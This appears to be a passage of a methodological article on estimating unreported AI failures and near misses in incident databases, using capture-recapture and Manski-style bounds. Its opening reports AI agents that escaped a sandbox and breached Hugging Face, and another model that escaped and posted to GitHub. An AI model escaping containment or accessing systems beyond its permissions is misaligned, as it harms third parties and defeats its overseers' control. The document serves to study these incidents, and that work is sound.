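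Suppose the agents had escaped the sandbox and found nothing worth attacking. Hugging Face would have had no intrusion to notice and announce on 16 July, and outsiders would have learned of the escape only if OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI does sometimes disclose such cases. The day before it acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, it described a different model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. But outsiders cannot tell from voluntary disclosures how many similar escapes remain private.

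GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. It recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses. KQED noted in July that silence from developers such as Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI didn't show that they had no such incidents. By September, Mission Local was reporting that Meta had also disclosed unauthorised access by its systems, although the access may have happened after July.

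Even the published investigation of the breach covered only 18 days. OpenAI let outside researchers examine activity from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. The investigation therefore left out any harmless failures before 26 June, which would help in judging how often the agents misbehaved before they hurt another company.

### Why many harmless entries are not near misses

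Near misses are scarce in public records, but harmless entries can be plentiful. Researchers and security firms look for ways to make AI systems fail, and they can publish what they find even if nobody was harmed and no journalist reported it. They have good reasons to publish, such as getting a conference paper or attracting customers.

A published demonstration passes the first three filters almost automatically, because the people who produced the failure know it happened, know it involved AI and have written it down. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers disclose 80% of their successful demonstrations, the database captures half of those disclosed, and half of those captured fit its scope. The chance of an entry is 20%, compared with 16.2% for the hospital injuries. The selection ratio is about 0.8, so the bias now favors demonstrations over injuries.

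In the Agent Incident Registry, 255 of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted involved no realized harm. Only four of those 255 were failures without an attacker, the category that would include an agent deleting a file that somebody then restored. Some of the other 251 may be real attacks that a defender stopped, but most are reported vulnerabilities and research demonstrations.

Treating all 255 as near misses would badly distort an estimate of how often failures in ordinary use cause harm. A demonstration shows that a failure is possible under conditions the researcher chose, often after many attempts, but not how often users encounter the failure or how often someone catches it in time. Anyone using the harmless entries therefore needs to separate demonstrations from near misses before estimating how many of each are missing, because a single selection ratio can't describe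 both.

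## Estimate how many cases are missing

The *missing fraction* is the share of all relevant events that a record does not contain. If a record holds 40 of 200 events, its missing fraction is 80%. Readers need at least a rough limit on this number to know which conclusions the record still allows. If the missing events might outnumber the recorded ones a thousand to one, the true share of harmful failures could be almost anywhere between 0% and 100%.

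The missing fraction also depends on the type of event. In the invented example of the drug-dosing tool, the record omits 84% of injuries and 99.9% of near misses. An estimate for injuries would be badly wrong for near misses, even with the same tool and hospitals.

### Looking up events from a second source

If a second source collects events independently, the share of its events that also appear in the failure record estimates the record's coverage, and the remaining share estimates the fraction missing. Two recent studies searched in the opposite direction, looking for AI incidents in company filings, so their results don't estimate how much AIID misses, though they are easy to misread that way.

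In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched each company's SEC filings for the 12 months after the incident. The filings mentioned four incidents specifically and three more only through a related legal consequence, for a total of seven out of 307, or 2.3%.

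| | In AIID | Not in AIID |
|---|---|---|
| In company filings | 7 | Not counted |
| Not in company filings | 300 | Unknown |

The study fills in the left-hand column, which gives the filings' coverage of AIID. To get AIID's coverage of the filings, we would also need the top row, which shows how many AI incidents companies mention in their filings and how many of those are in AIID. Suppose somebody read every filing from the same 21 companies and found 14 AI incidents, seven of them in AIID. AIID's coverage would be 50%, although the filings' coverage of AIID is 2.3%.

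Even that 50% would apply only to failures important enough to mention to investors. Two of the companies that disclosed an incident, Zillow and General Motors, reported financial effects of about $304 million and $478 million. Journalists are likely to cover losses of that size, so AIID probably holds a larger share of these events than of smaller failures. The comparison would include almost no near misses.

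The companies are also unusual. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and Chincholikar and Chawla had to exclude 243 incidents involving private companies. They warn against generalising their rates to all corporate AI incidents.

In a larger comparison, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into 9,001 incidents, of which 1,901 involved a company with SEC filings from both before and after the event. It classed half of the 1,901 as "missed", meaning that the company's filings mentioned that type of risk neither before nor after the incident. When Microsoft's Bing Chat made things up, for example, the incident counted as covered because Microsoft had already warned investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed". The result therefore doesn't mean that half of all AI incidents are missing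 from public records.

Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, which is a better measure of how well the filings cover actual events. This is close to the 1.3% that Chincholikar and Chawla found for specific disclosures, but both studies draw on AIID, so they don't confirm each other as strongly as two separate samples would. All 1,901 incidents came from public records, so neither study could find an incident that those records had missed.

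### Estimating the total from the overlap between two lists

Capture-recapture uses the number of events that are on both of two lists to estimate how many are on neither. Ecologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch are already marked.

Suppose there are *N* events in total. The first list has *n*₁ of them, the second has *n*₂, and *m* events are on both. The first list then covers *n*₁/*N* of all events. If being on the second list makes an event neither more nor less likely to be on the first, the first list should cover the same share of the second list's events, which is *m*/*n*₂. Setting the two shares equal gives:

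*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

On 17 June 2026, AIID had 1,505 records and AIAAIC had 2,249. There seems to be no published count of the events those two snapshots share, so the 700 used here is only illustrative. The formula gives 1,505 × 2,249 / 700, or about 4,800 events. Together, the two lists would hold 3,054 different events, so about 1,800 would be on neither list, and AIID would be missing 69% of the estimated total.

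Allmendinger and colleagues merged AIID and AIAAIC records of the same event, which left 2,872 incidents. The June lists add up to 3,754 records, which suggests that about 880 events were on both lists. Removing this overlap would lower the total to about 3,800. This estimate is rough because Allmendinger and colleagues used copies from September, left out incidents from before 2016, and may have merged some records within a single list.

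The result also depends on how well researchers recognise the same event in two lists, because each missed match lowers *m* and raises the estimated total. In Wang and colleagues' small comparison of "agent" titles, AIID held six of the 20 AIAAIC entries, or 30%. Their main search retrieved 979 records from the two lists, but only 29 were duplicates. By that measure, AIID held less than 5% of the AIAAIC records. The search may have retrieved only one list's record of some events that were in both, and comparing titles and descriptions may have missed other matches.

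Good practice for building a catalogue can make this problem worse. Allmendinger and colleagues told their language models to keep two records apart when in doubt, because wrongly merging them would erase an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. But capture-recapture estimates based on the merged data would tend to be too high.

The two lists must also be meant to record the same kind of event. Some controversies in AIAAIC could never qualify for AIID. If 749 of AIAAIC's records were outside AIID's scope, that list would shrink to 1,500 and the estimated total would fall from 4,800 to about 3,200.

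### Why shared news sources make the total too low

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, but AIID and AIAAIC both depend heavily on the news. A widely reported failure is likely to enter both, so the lists are dependent even if their editors never look at each other's work. Failures that no journalist covers are likely to be missing from both.

Suppose there were 10,000 failures, of which 1,000 got wide coverage and 9,000 got little. Each list independently includes 60% of the widely covered failures and 10% of the others, so each has 600 + 900 = 1,500 failures. About 36% of the first group and 1% of the second appear on both lists, or 360 + 90 = 450 failures. The formula gives 1,500 × 1,500 / 450 = 5,000, half the true number.

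*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in medicine. Researchers have used death certificates and hospital discharge records as the two lists for a cancer registry. Both are more likely to include severe cases, so more people are missing from both lists than the overlap suggests.

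An odds ratio measures this dependence. For the two AI lists, it is the odds that an event is on AIID if it is on AIAAIC, divided by the odds that it is on AIID if it isn't on AIAAIC. An odds ratio of 1 means the lists are independent, and a higher one means that the same events tend to enter both. If *x* is the number of events on neither list, then:

odds ratio = *m* × *x* / (events only on AIID × events only on AIAAIC)

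We can rearrange this to find *x* for any odds ratio we think plausible. With an overlap of 700, there are 805 events only on AIID and 1,549 only on AIAAIC. If the lists are independent, *x* is 805 × 1,549 / 700, or about 1,800 events on neither list. An odds ratio of 5 makes that number five times as large, about 8,900. Adding the 3,054 events on at least one list brings the total to about 12,000.

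| Odds ratio | Total if 700 events are shared | AIID's missing fraction | Total if 880 events are shared | AIID's missing fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,800 | 69% | 3,800 | 61% |
| 2 | 6,600 | 77% | 4,800 | 69% |
| 5 | 12,000 | 87% | 7,700 | 81% |
| 10 | 21,000 | 93% | 12,600 | 88% |

We can't determine from the two lists which row is right, because the odds ratio depends on the number of events on neither list, which is what we want to estimate. Sun and colleagues suggest choosing a range for the odds ratio and reporting the range of totals that follows. If any value from 1 to 5 is defensible, an overlap of 700 gives a range of 4,800 to 12,000 events. These limits are *identification bounds*. More events on the lists would not narrow them, because their width comes from not knowing the odds ratio. Chance variation in the overlap widens the range further.

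One guide to a reasonable odds ratio for AI records is the example with 10,000 failures, where it is about 3. That example includes only one cause of dependence, and the ratio would be higher if curators also took leads from each other's lists. The Agent Incident Registry would make a particularly poor second list because its curators searched existing incident databases. Someone who is confident only that the dependence is positive can still use the simple formula to estimate the minimum total.

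Dependence can also be negative. Sun and colleagues mention clinics that serve different areas, so a patient at one is unlikely to appear at another. If AIID and AIAAIC specialised in different countries, their overlap would be small and the simple formula would overestimate the total. Positive dependence is more likely because both rely on prominent news stories, but this is worth checking for a narrower topic or a single language.

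### Events that neither list could record

We can't use the overlap to count events that had no chance of entering either list. Suppose lawyers caught invented citations in 100,000 private drafts last year and told nobody. Neither list would gain an entry and the overlap would stay at 700, so the simple formula would still give 4,800. To get the right total we would need to use an odds ratio of about 57, and we couldn't work out that number from the lists.

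This is a serious limit for near misses. If the overlap consists mostly of harmful events, the estimate will mostly cover harmful events, and scaling it up to include near misses would be a guess. Someone could instead apply the formula to near misses alone, but the counts would probably be too small for a stable estimate. If one list had 15 near misses and the other had 20, the estimate would be 300 if they shared one and 150 if they shared two. If they shared none, the formula would give no estimate.

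### Using more sources or a random sample

Having more than two lists can help, because researchers can check how some lists overlap among the events that another list found. Zens and Sigman (2026) used this approach for deaths at sea in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*. The UN's Missing Migrants Project recorded 1,562 deadly incidents on the route between 2014 and 2025, with 25,712 people dead or missing. Zens and Sigman sorted the sources for each incident into four types: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. They modelled how often each combination of sources reported an incident and how this varied with the number of deaths.

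An estimated 2,170 to 2,952 deadly incidents happened, so the record held 53% to 72% of them. It held a larger share of the deaths, 62% to 81%, because incidents with more deaths were more likely to be reported. The model allows for dependence between sources because journalists may write stories from government press releases.

The project's staff collected all of the reports, so the four types of source are not separate lists. Zens and Sigman therefore describe their result as the number of incidents missing from what the project tries to record. Someone could also sort AIID's sources by type, such as news reports, court documents and company statements, but the result would likewise estimate only how many more incidents AIID's editors would have accepted if they had found them. That excludes most harmless failures.

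The record of deaths at sea missed perhaps 28% to 47% of incidents in which at least one person died, even though the UN, governments and charities all watch the route. Records of AI failures that hurt nobody are probably much less complete.

Adding more lists doesn't remove the need for an assumption. With *k* lists there are 2^*k* combinations of lists an event can be on, including none, and researchers can count the events in every combination except none. Sun and colleagues show that the number of events on no list depends on a measure of dependence among all *k* lists together, which researchers can't estimate from those counts.

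A random sample solves the problem of dependence if there is a complete register to sample from. In *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimated how many breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area had seen their cancer return. Hospitals had reported some recurrences, but possibly not all. The researchers drew 200 patients at random from a cancer registry and had trained staff check their medical records. Because the sample was random, patients with unreported recurrences were as likely to be chosen as anyone else.

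The simplest estimate divides the number of new cases found in the sample by the sampling rate, then adds the number of cases already reported. If hospitals had correctly reported 100 recurrences and a 10% sample found five more, the estimated total would be 100 + 5/0.1 = 150. Ge and colleagues also correct for reports that turn out to be wrong. Nobody has a register of all AI use to sample from, but a company could draw a random sample from its own logs.

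### Comparing a record with a fuller count

In some fields, people can count events without relying on reports. Collisions between vehicles and wild animals, for example, often leave a carcass by the road. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Montana, where the transport department counted 60,858 carcasses over a decade and the highway patrol logged 23,718 collisions. If each carcass came from a separate collision, the patrol recorded at most 39% of them. The true share would be lower if some animals died away from the road. The paper also cites research in which road crews found five to ten carcasses for each collision in a police report, which would put the share at no more than 10% to 20%.

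North Dakota's crash records are an even closer parallel to AI records that focus on harm. In 2013, the state stopped requiring reports of crashes in which nobody was injured or killed. Reported wildlife collisions fell from 3,488 a year to 133. Unless the actual number of collisions also changed greatly, the new rule left out about 96% of the collisions that people had been reporting. Many of these crashes presumably damaged a car, so they were not near misses, but they show how many cases a record can lose when it covers only more serious outcomes.

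Applying any of these percentages directly to AI would be a mistake. A driver who hits a deer knows what happened, and a road crew can find the carcass even if the driver tells nobody, but a chatbot's mistake may leave no evidence once a user corrects it. The figures also vary widely within one field, and the change in North Dakota shows that a single rule can change them very quickly.

Borrowed figures would also give a very wide range. If AIID captured 39% of events, the maximum from Montana, its 1,505 records would represent about 3,900 events. At the 4.8% reporting rate for consumer fraud, they would represent about 31,000. Researchers can reasonably try several such figures and see whether a conclusion holds for all of them, as long as they don't present any of them as a measurement of AI failures. Estimates from companies' usage data avoid borrowing from another field, but they are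 possible only where a company publishes the data.

### Hiding known cases to test the method

Before trusting an estimate of missing cases, we can test the method by hiding some known cases and checking whether it correctly estimates how many we hid.

Bello and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 4.9 million police crash records from four US states. They removed any field that gave the answer away, such as one listing an animal as the first thing the vehicle hit. They then trained a model to recognise wildlife collisions from details such as the time of day, the lighting and the number of vehicles.

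Counting the records that the model flags would give a biased estimate, because the model misses some wildlife collisions and flags some ordinary crashes. But if we know how often it makes each mistake, we can correct for both:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For example, suppose a model flags 10% of all records, and we know it flags 80% of wildlife collisions and 5% of other crashes. The true share of wildlife collisions is then (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 6.7%. Bello and colleagues tested this correction and a related method that uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no outputs.

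The main test relabelled half of Colorado's known wildlife collisions as ordinary crashes, which hid collisions equal to 1.91% of all crash records. The method based on probabilities estimated this share at 1.89%. With three-quarters of the collisions hidden, the estimate was 2.84% and the true figure 2.86%.

These results are impressive, but the test was easier than the real task. The model seems to have learned from the correct labels before the researchers hid any cases, whereas an agency that doubts its labels has no correct set to learn from. In a separate test, Bello and colleagues retrained the model on the altered labels. With half the collisions hidden, it flagged 86% of the hidden ones. That is encouraging for finding individual cases, but it doesn't test the estimate of the total.

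The method did much worse when the researchers trained the model on three states and applied it to the fourth. In Colorado, it estimated that wildlife collisions made up 3.6% of crash records, close to the true 3.8%. But its estimates for Iowa were between 1% and 3% when the true figure was 14%, and its estimates for Illinois were close to zero when the true figure was 5.3%. A model trained on failures of customer-service chatbots could be just as far off for coding agents, and nobody would detect the error without a test.

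The method also needs a record to examine. It can find a wildlife collision that a police officer labelled as an ordinary crash, but not one that nobody reported. For AI failures, the closest use would be to search existing reports that don't say whether AI was involved, such as a hospital's safety reports. The method couldn't estimate how many dosing errors nurses corrected without writing anything down.

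The most important choice in a recovery test is which cases to hide. Bello and colleagues assume that the missing labels are spread fairly evenly, and they warn that the estimate gets worse if an agency leaves out one particular kind of crash. They also describe a study by Snow, Porter and Williams, who deleted reports of deer and moose collisions at random and found that their conclusions held until about 70% were gone. Harmless AI failures are much more likely to be missing than harmful ones, so the gaps in AI failure records aren't random.

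Suppose a company has a complete log of 1,000 agent failures, half of which caused harm. If we hide half of the log at random, about 250 harmful and 250 harmless failures remain, and doubling both numbers gives roughly the original counts. If we instead hide 50 harmful failures and 450 harmless ones, half of the log still remains, but it contains 450 harmful failures and 50 harmless ones. Doubling these numbers gives the correct total of 1,000 but puts the harmful share at 90% instead of 50%. A useful test for AI records would therefore hide mostly harmless cases and check the estimates for harmful and harmless failures separately.

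## Compute bounds on a share

Once we have a plausible range for the missing fraction, we can calculate how far the missing cases could move a share. In the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker (95%) ended in realized harm. We want to bound the share of all such failures between 2022 and early September 2026, recorded or not, that harmed a real party.

This share matters for decisions about oversight because it corresponds to the probability that a failure leads to harm, which is one term in Srivastava and Sah's formula for expected loss. If the true value were 95%, people and safeguards would be preventing harm in only about one failure in 20. To allow for unreported incidents, Srivastava and Sah recommend bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski, but they don't calculate any.

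### Worst-case bounds

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, derives the bounds from the law of total probability. According to this law, the share in a whole population is the average of the shares in its parts, weighted by the size of each part. Here the two parts are the recorded failures and the missing ones. If *s* is the share of recorded failures that caused harm, *u* is the missing fraction, and *m* is the share of missing failures that caused harm, then:

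true share = *s*(1 − *u*) + *mu*

We can read *s* from AIR, but *m* could be anything from 0 to 1. The true share is lowest if none of the missing failures caused harm and highest if all of them did:

*s*(1 − *u*) ≤ true share ≤ *s*(1 − *u*) + *u*

The gap between the two limits is always *u*. Without another assumption no narrower range is safe, because either extreme could be true.

Nobody has estimated the missing fraction for AIR's 92 failures. If it were 50%, the lower limit would be 0.946 × 0.5, or 47%, and the upper limit would be 50 percentage points higher, or 97%.

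| Missing fraction | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 95% |
| 50% | 47% | 97% |
| 80% | 19% | 99% |
| 90% | 9% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | Almost 100% |

If the missing fraction is itself uncertain, the cautious choice is the row for its highest plausible value.

We can also calculate how many missing cases would overturn a claim. Judging by AIR's figures, most failures without an attacker cause harm. If AIR had left out 82 near misses and no harmful failures, there would be 174 failures in all, 87 of them harmful. That is exactly half, so the claim would be false.

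AIR has probably missed some harmful failures too, and each of those offsets one missing near miss. The claim is therefore false if the missing near misses outnumber the missing harmful failures by at least 82. For example, if 500 harmful failures are missing, the claim is false if at least 582 near misses are missing. People have used AI agents very widely since 2022, and restoring a deleted file is easy, so a surplus of at least 82 near misses seems likely.

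Collecting more records in the same way would not narrow the bounds. Suppose AIR grew tenfold, to 920 failures, 870 of them harmful, and still held half of all failures. The 95% sampling interval, which reflects only chance variation, would shrink from 88–98% to 93–96%. The worst-case bounds would still be 47% and 97%, because the number of missing failures would also have grown tenfold. Narrowing them would require a different kind of data, such as companies' internal logs, or a defensible assumption about the missing cases.

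### Weighting harmless failures by the selection ratio

One such assumption concerns the selection ratio, *k*. If we know the chance that each kind of failure enters the record, we can estimate the true number of each kind by dividing the recorded number by that chance. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) uses the same step to restate Manski's bounds.

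Suppose that a harmful failure has probability *q* of entering AIR, so a harmless one has probability *q*/*k*. The 87 recorded harmful failures then represent 87/*q* failures, and the five harmless ones represent 5*k*/*q*. When we divide the harmful failures by the total, *q* cancels out:

true share = 87 / (87 + 5*k*)

In effect, each recorded near miss stands for *k* times as many real events as each recorded harmful failure.

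| Selection ratio | True share of failures that caused harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 17.4 | 50% |
| 100 | 15% |

The highest and lowest values in this table would lead to very different decisions. In their invented credit-scoring example, Srivastava and Sah assume that 85% of failures cause harm when the system is highly automated and 15% when people review the larger approvals. AIR's figures fit 85% if *k* is about 3 and 15% if *k* is about 100.

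A ratio of 17.4 could easily build up over the six filters between a failure and a public record. If each filter passed harmful failures about 1.6 times as often as harmless ones, the combined ratio would be about 17. The invented probabilities for the drug-dosing tool gave a ratio of 144, which would put the share of AIR's failures that caused harm at 11%.

This formula doesn't use the missing fraction, but the selection ratio *k* must be consistent with it. If AIR holds half of all failures, 92 are missing. *k* is then highest, at 19.4, if all 92 were harmless, because AIR would hold every harmful failure but only five of 97 harmless ones. A *k* of 100 is possible only if AIR is missing at least 84% of all failures.

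The formula also fails if a record contains no harmless cases. Multiplying zero by *k* gives zero, so the estimated share would be 100% no matter how unlikely near misses were to be recorded. The worst-case bounds don't have this problem.

### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

The table shows how several assumptions would narrow the range for AIR's 92 failures. The first three rows are calculated on the assumption that half of all failures are missing. The last two can be calculated without knowing what fraction is missing.

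| Assumption | Range for the true share |
|---|---|
| None | 47% to 97% |
| Harmful failures are at least as likely to enter the record as harmless ones | 47% to 95% |
| The harmful share is 20 to 60 points lower among missing failures than among recorded ones | 65% to 85% |
| The selection ratio is between 1 and 10 | 64% to 95% |
| Failures are missing at random | 95% |

Data are *missing at random* if the chance that a case is missing does not depend on its outcome. For AIR, *k* would then be 1 and the true share would equal the recorded 95%. Manski considers the assumption credible in an ideal randomized experiment but rarely in observational data. It is particularly hard to believe for AI failures, because harm is often why people report them. A company could make the assumption true for its own failures by drawing a random sample from its logs and publishing every case in the sample.

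The statistician Donald Rubin argued that researchers can have more confidence in this assumption as they account for more background information. For AIR, they might compare only failures of the same product in the same year. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reply that extra information doesn't generally make the assumption more credible. Their reply is convincing here because if a coding agent deletes two databases in the same week and only one has a backup, the public is much more likely to hear about the one without a backup.

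*Monotone selection* is the weaker assumption that harmful failures are at least as likely to enter the record as harmless ones. Under it, the true share of harmful failures can't be higher than the recorded share. The assumption is easy to believe for failures in ordinary use, but it barely lowers the upper bound for the 92 failures, because their recorded share is close to 100%.

Assuming monotone selection would narrow the bounds much more for a low share. In AIR's primary population, the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. If half of the relevant events were missing, the worst-case bounds would be 12% and 62%, and monotone selection would lower the upper bound to 24%. But the assumption is hard to defend for this population, because most of the harmless records are vulnerability reports and demonstrations that researchers chose to publish.

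Capping *k* is more useful for the 92 failures. With a cap of 10, the true share would be at least 64%, so the claim that most failures cause harm would still hold. With a cap of 100, the lower limit would be 15%. To support a cap of 10, a researcher could sort the failures in several companies' complete logs into harmful and harmless, then check what proportion of each kind had become public. If AIR contained 20% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones, the ratio for those companies would be 10. Companies that agree to share their logs may be unusually open about near misses, so the ratio could well be higher elsewhere.

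Dominitz and Manski also describe *bounded-variation* assumptions, which limit how much recorded and missing cases can differ. If the harmful share is *d* lower among missing failures than among recorded ones, the true share is *s* − *du*. With half of all failures missing, a difference of 20 to 60 percentage points gives a true share of 65% to 85%. Choosing the difference is the hard part. For opinion polls, Dominitz and Manski suggest following up people who didn't respond and comparing the results with the election. The AI equivalent would be to investigate a sample of failures that never became public.

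It may be easier to judge how much the missing failures would have to differ from the recorded ones to overturn a claim. If half of all failures were missing, harm would still be the usual outcome unless about 5% or fewer of the missing failures were harmful. If 90% were missing, that threshold would rise to 45%, and a share that low is much more plausible.

Combining several sources can also narrow the range. Manski gives the example of three doctors with incomplete data on whether their patients survived. The bounds on survival are 40–70% for one doctor, 20–60% for another and 50–100% for the third. If the true survival rate is the same for all three, it must lie within all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The narrowest range, 40–70%, does not affect this result.

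Someone could do the same with AIR and a company's internal records. But this works only if the same share of failures causes harm in both, and AIR covers systems as different as robotaxis and coding agents. If the two ranges didn't overlap, either the shares would differ or at least one range would be wrong.

### Using a proxy for the missing outcomes

Sometimes the outcome of a case is missing but other information about it is available. Chen and colleagues study customer-service platforms where many customers never rate the service. The platform still has a transcript of each conversation, which a language model can use to estimate how well the service went.

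They call this judgment a *weak shadow variable*. It doesn't have to be accurate, but among customers with the same true opinion and background characteristics, it must not be related to whether the customer left a rating. The pattern of judgments in the unrated conversations then limits what the missing ratings could have been.

Suppose a company's log contains 1,000 AI agent failures, but staff investigated only 200 and found that 160 had caused harm. The worst-case bounds on the share of all 1,000 that caused harm are 16% and 96%. The log also records whether somebody reversed the agent's action within ten minutes. Somebody did so in 10% of the investigated failures that caused harm, 70% of the investigated failures that didn't, and 62.5% of the 800 that staff didn't investigate.

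If quick reversals are as common among harmful failures that nobody investigated as among those that staff investigated, and likewise for harmless failures, we can solve for *m*, the harmful share of the other 800:

0.10*m* + 0.70(1 − *m*) = 0.625

This gives *m* = 12.5%, or 100 harmful failures. Adding the 160 that staff found brings the total to 260, so 26% of all the failures caused harm, compared with 80% of the investigated ones.

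Here the proxy gives a single value for the share because there are only two outcomes and reversals are much more common with one than the other. With more outcomes, such as no harm, minor harm and serious harm, a yes-or-no proxy would generally give only a range.

The condition could easily fail, because staff might investigate mainly when nobody managed to reverse the action. Quick reversals would then be more common among the harmless failures they ignored. If the true figure for those failures were 80% instead of 70%, *m* would double to 25%, and the overall share would be 36%.

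The available data can't show whether the condition holds, so Chen and colleagues suggest recalculating the bounds, allowing for larger and larger violations of it. They also recommend asking the language model about the quality of the service and not about the customer's personality, which may affect both the model's judgment and the customer's decision to leave a rating.

In partly simulated tests with real customer-service conversations, the proxies made the bounds about 89% narrower. The conversations with missing ratings still had complete transcripts, so proxies could improve estimates from a company's own logs, but not estimates of near misses that nobody recorded.

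### When the bounds are too wide to settle a decision

Critics have long objected that worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful. In 1954, the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similarly cautious calculation for surveys in which some people don't respond, but Cochran later decided that the possible errors it produced were too large for it to be useful.

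When few people respond to an opinion poll, these bounds can be too wide to be useful. Dominitz and Manski describe a US election poll from May 2024 in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

Manski argues for starting with the worst-case bounds anyway because of what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, under which conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. People who disagree about how AI failures reach the public can all accept these bounds, provided they accept the figure for the missing fraction. Researchers can then add assumptions one at a time, so readers can see how much each one narrows the range and decide whether the extra precision is worth the stronger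 assumption. If researchers start with a single figure such as 95%, readers can't see how much of it comes from the data and how much from assuming that the missing failures resemble the recorded ones.

After computing the worst-case bounds, we can add assumptions supported by what we know. Dominitz and Manski call someone who ignores credible information when making a decision a "nihilist", but they say that avoiding all assumptions isn't nihilistic when researchers understand little about why data are missing. For AI failures, we know that harm makes a failure easier to detect, trace and report. This is enough to justify assuming monotone selection for failures in ordinary use, but not a cap of 10 on the selection ratio.

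Even wide bounds can settle a decision. Suppose a company expects an AI agent to fail 1,000 times a year, with each harmful failure costing $1,000, and that requiring a person to approve the agent's actions would prevent all of this harm. If the range of 47% to 97% applied to this agent, approval would prevent between $470,000 and $970,000 in losses a year. Approval would then be worth its cost at $300,000 a year but not at $1.2 million, wherever the true share lay in the range.

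If the approval step costs $600,000, whether to buy it depends on the true share. One way to choose is the *minimax-regret* rule, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the better choice. If the company buys, its largest loss is $600,000 − $470,000 = $130,000, when the true share is 47%. If it doesn't buy, its largest loss is $970,000 − $600,000 = $370,000, when the true share is 97%, so under this rule the company would buy.

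Manski shows that splitting the decision can reduce the largest possible regret further. If cost and benefit are both proportional to coverage, the company could require approval for 74% of the agent's work. Its regret would then be largest, at about $96,000, if the true share was either 47% or 97%.

The rule doesn't make the evidence stronger, and other reasonable rules may give different answers. Someone who trusted a probability for each possible share could instead choose the option with the lowest expected loss. But the example shows that a decision-maker can act without assuming that 95% is correct.

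### Blank fields and disputed labels

The same arithmetic works for blank fields, where the missing fraction is known. Safeguard performance is blank in 80% of AIR's records, so worst-case bounds on the share in which safeguards failed would be 80 points wide. For example, if safeguards had failed in 90 of the 97 records where the field is filled in, the share for the whole registry could be anywhere from 18% to 99%.

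Disputed labels need a slightly different calculation. AIR's curators class 380 records as cases in which the agent acted, and 124 of these (33%) involved realized harm. The causal role is open to argument in 113 records, some of which the curators put in another category. Without the 113, this category has 315 records, of which 100 (32%) involved realized harm, which might suggest that the disputes hardly matter.

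Kumar and colleagues also calculated the lowest and highest possible shares. The share is lowest, at 27%, if every disputed harmless record counts as an agent action and no disputed harmful record does. It is highest, at 42%, if the reverse is true. This range is much wider than the one-point difference between 32% and 33%.

These are identification bounds, so a larger registry with the same proportion of disputes would not narrow them, but a clearer definition of when an agent has "acted" could. They cover only disputes about AIR's existing records. If AIR were also missing half of all relevant events, the combined bounds would be 13% and 71%.

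The labels for realized harm could also be wrong, and a few errors can change the estimated share substantially once we weight by the selection ratio. If five of AIR's 87 harmful failures were really near misses, the recorded share would fall from 95% to 89%, but the estimated true share at a selection ratio of 10 would fall from 64% to 45%.

### Sampling intervals and dominant sources

Kumar and colleagues give a 95% sampling interval of 20% to 29% for the 24% share of realized harm in AIR's primary population. The interval treats the 336 records as independent draws and allows only for chance variation in which ones were drawn, so it doesn't give the range in which the true share probably lies.

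The records aren't independent, because some websites supplied many of them. To allow for this, Kumar and colleagues resampled whole websites at random instead of individual records, recalculating the share each time for 10,000 repetitions. This widened the interval to 15% to 38%. The wider interval better reflects how much the result depends on which sources happened to be included, but it doesn't account for events that no source reported.

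They also removed the largest sources to see how the share changed.

| Records included | Realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 336 | 81 | 24% |
| Without the largest source | 81 of 261 | 31% |
| Without the ten largest sources | 67 of 166 | 40% |

The largest source, a website run by an independent security researcher, supplied 75 records, none of which involved realized harm. The ten largest sources supplied about half of all the records but only 14 of the 81 harmful ones. If a few prolific researchers had published less, AIR's harmful share would have been much higher, even if AI agents had behaved the same way.

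The 40% isn't a corrected estimate, because we have no reason to think the smaller sources are more representative. But it lies outside even the wider interval, which shows that a sampling interval may capture little of the effect of who chooses to publish.

Chance variation can still matter, especially when a result depends on very few cases. The sampling interval for AIR's 87 harmful failures out of 92 is 88% to 98%. With a selection ratio of 10, it widens to between 42% and 81%, because the calculation multiplies the five recorded near misses by ten, along with any chance variation in that number. Even if the ratio were known to be exactly 10, the 92 records would be too few to establish that most failures cause harm.

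## Test a comparison between kinds of system

In the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), 32 of the 59 records for fully autonomous agents (54%) involve realized harm, compared with 7 of the 83 for assistants (8%). A reader could easily conclude that failures are more likely to cause harm when agents are more autonomous.

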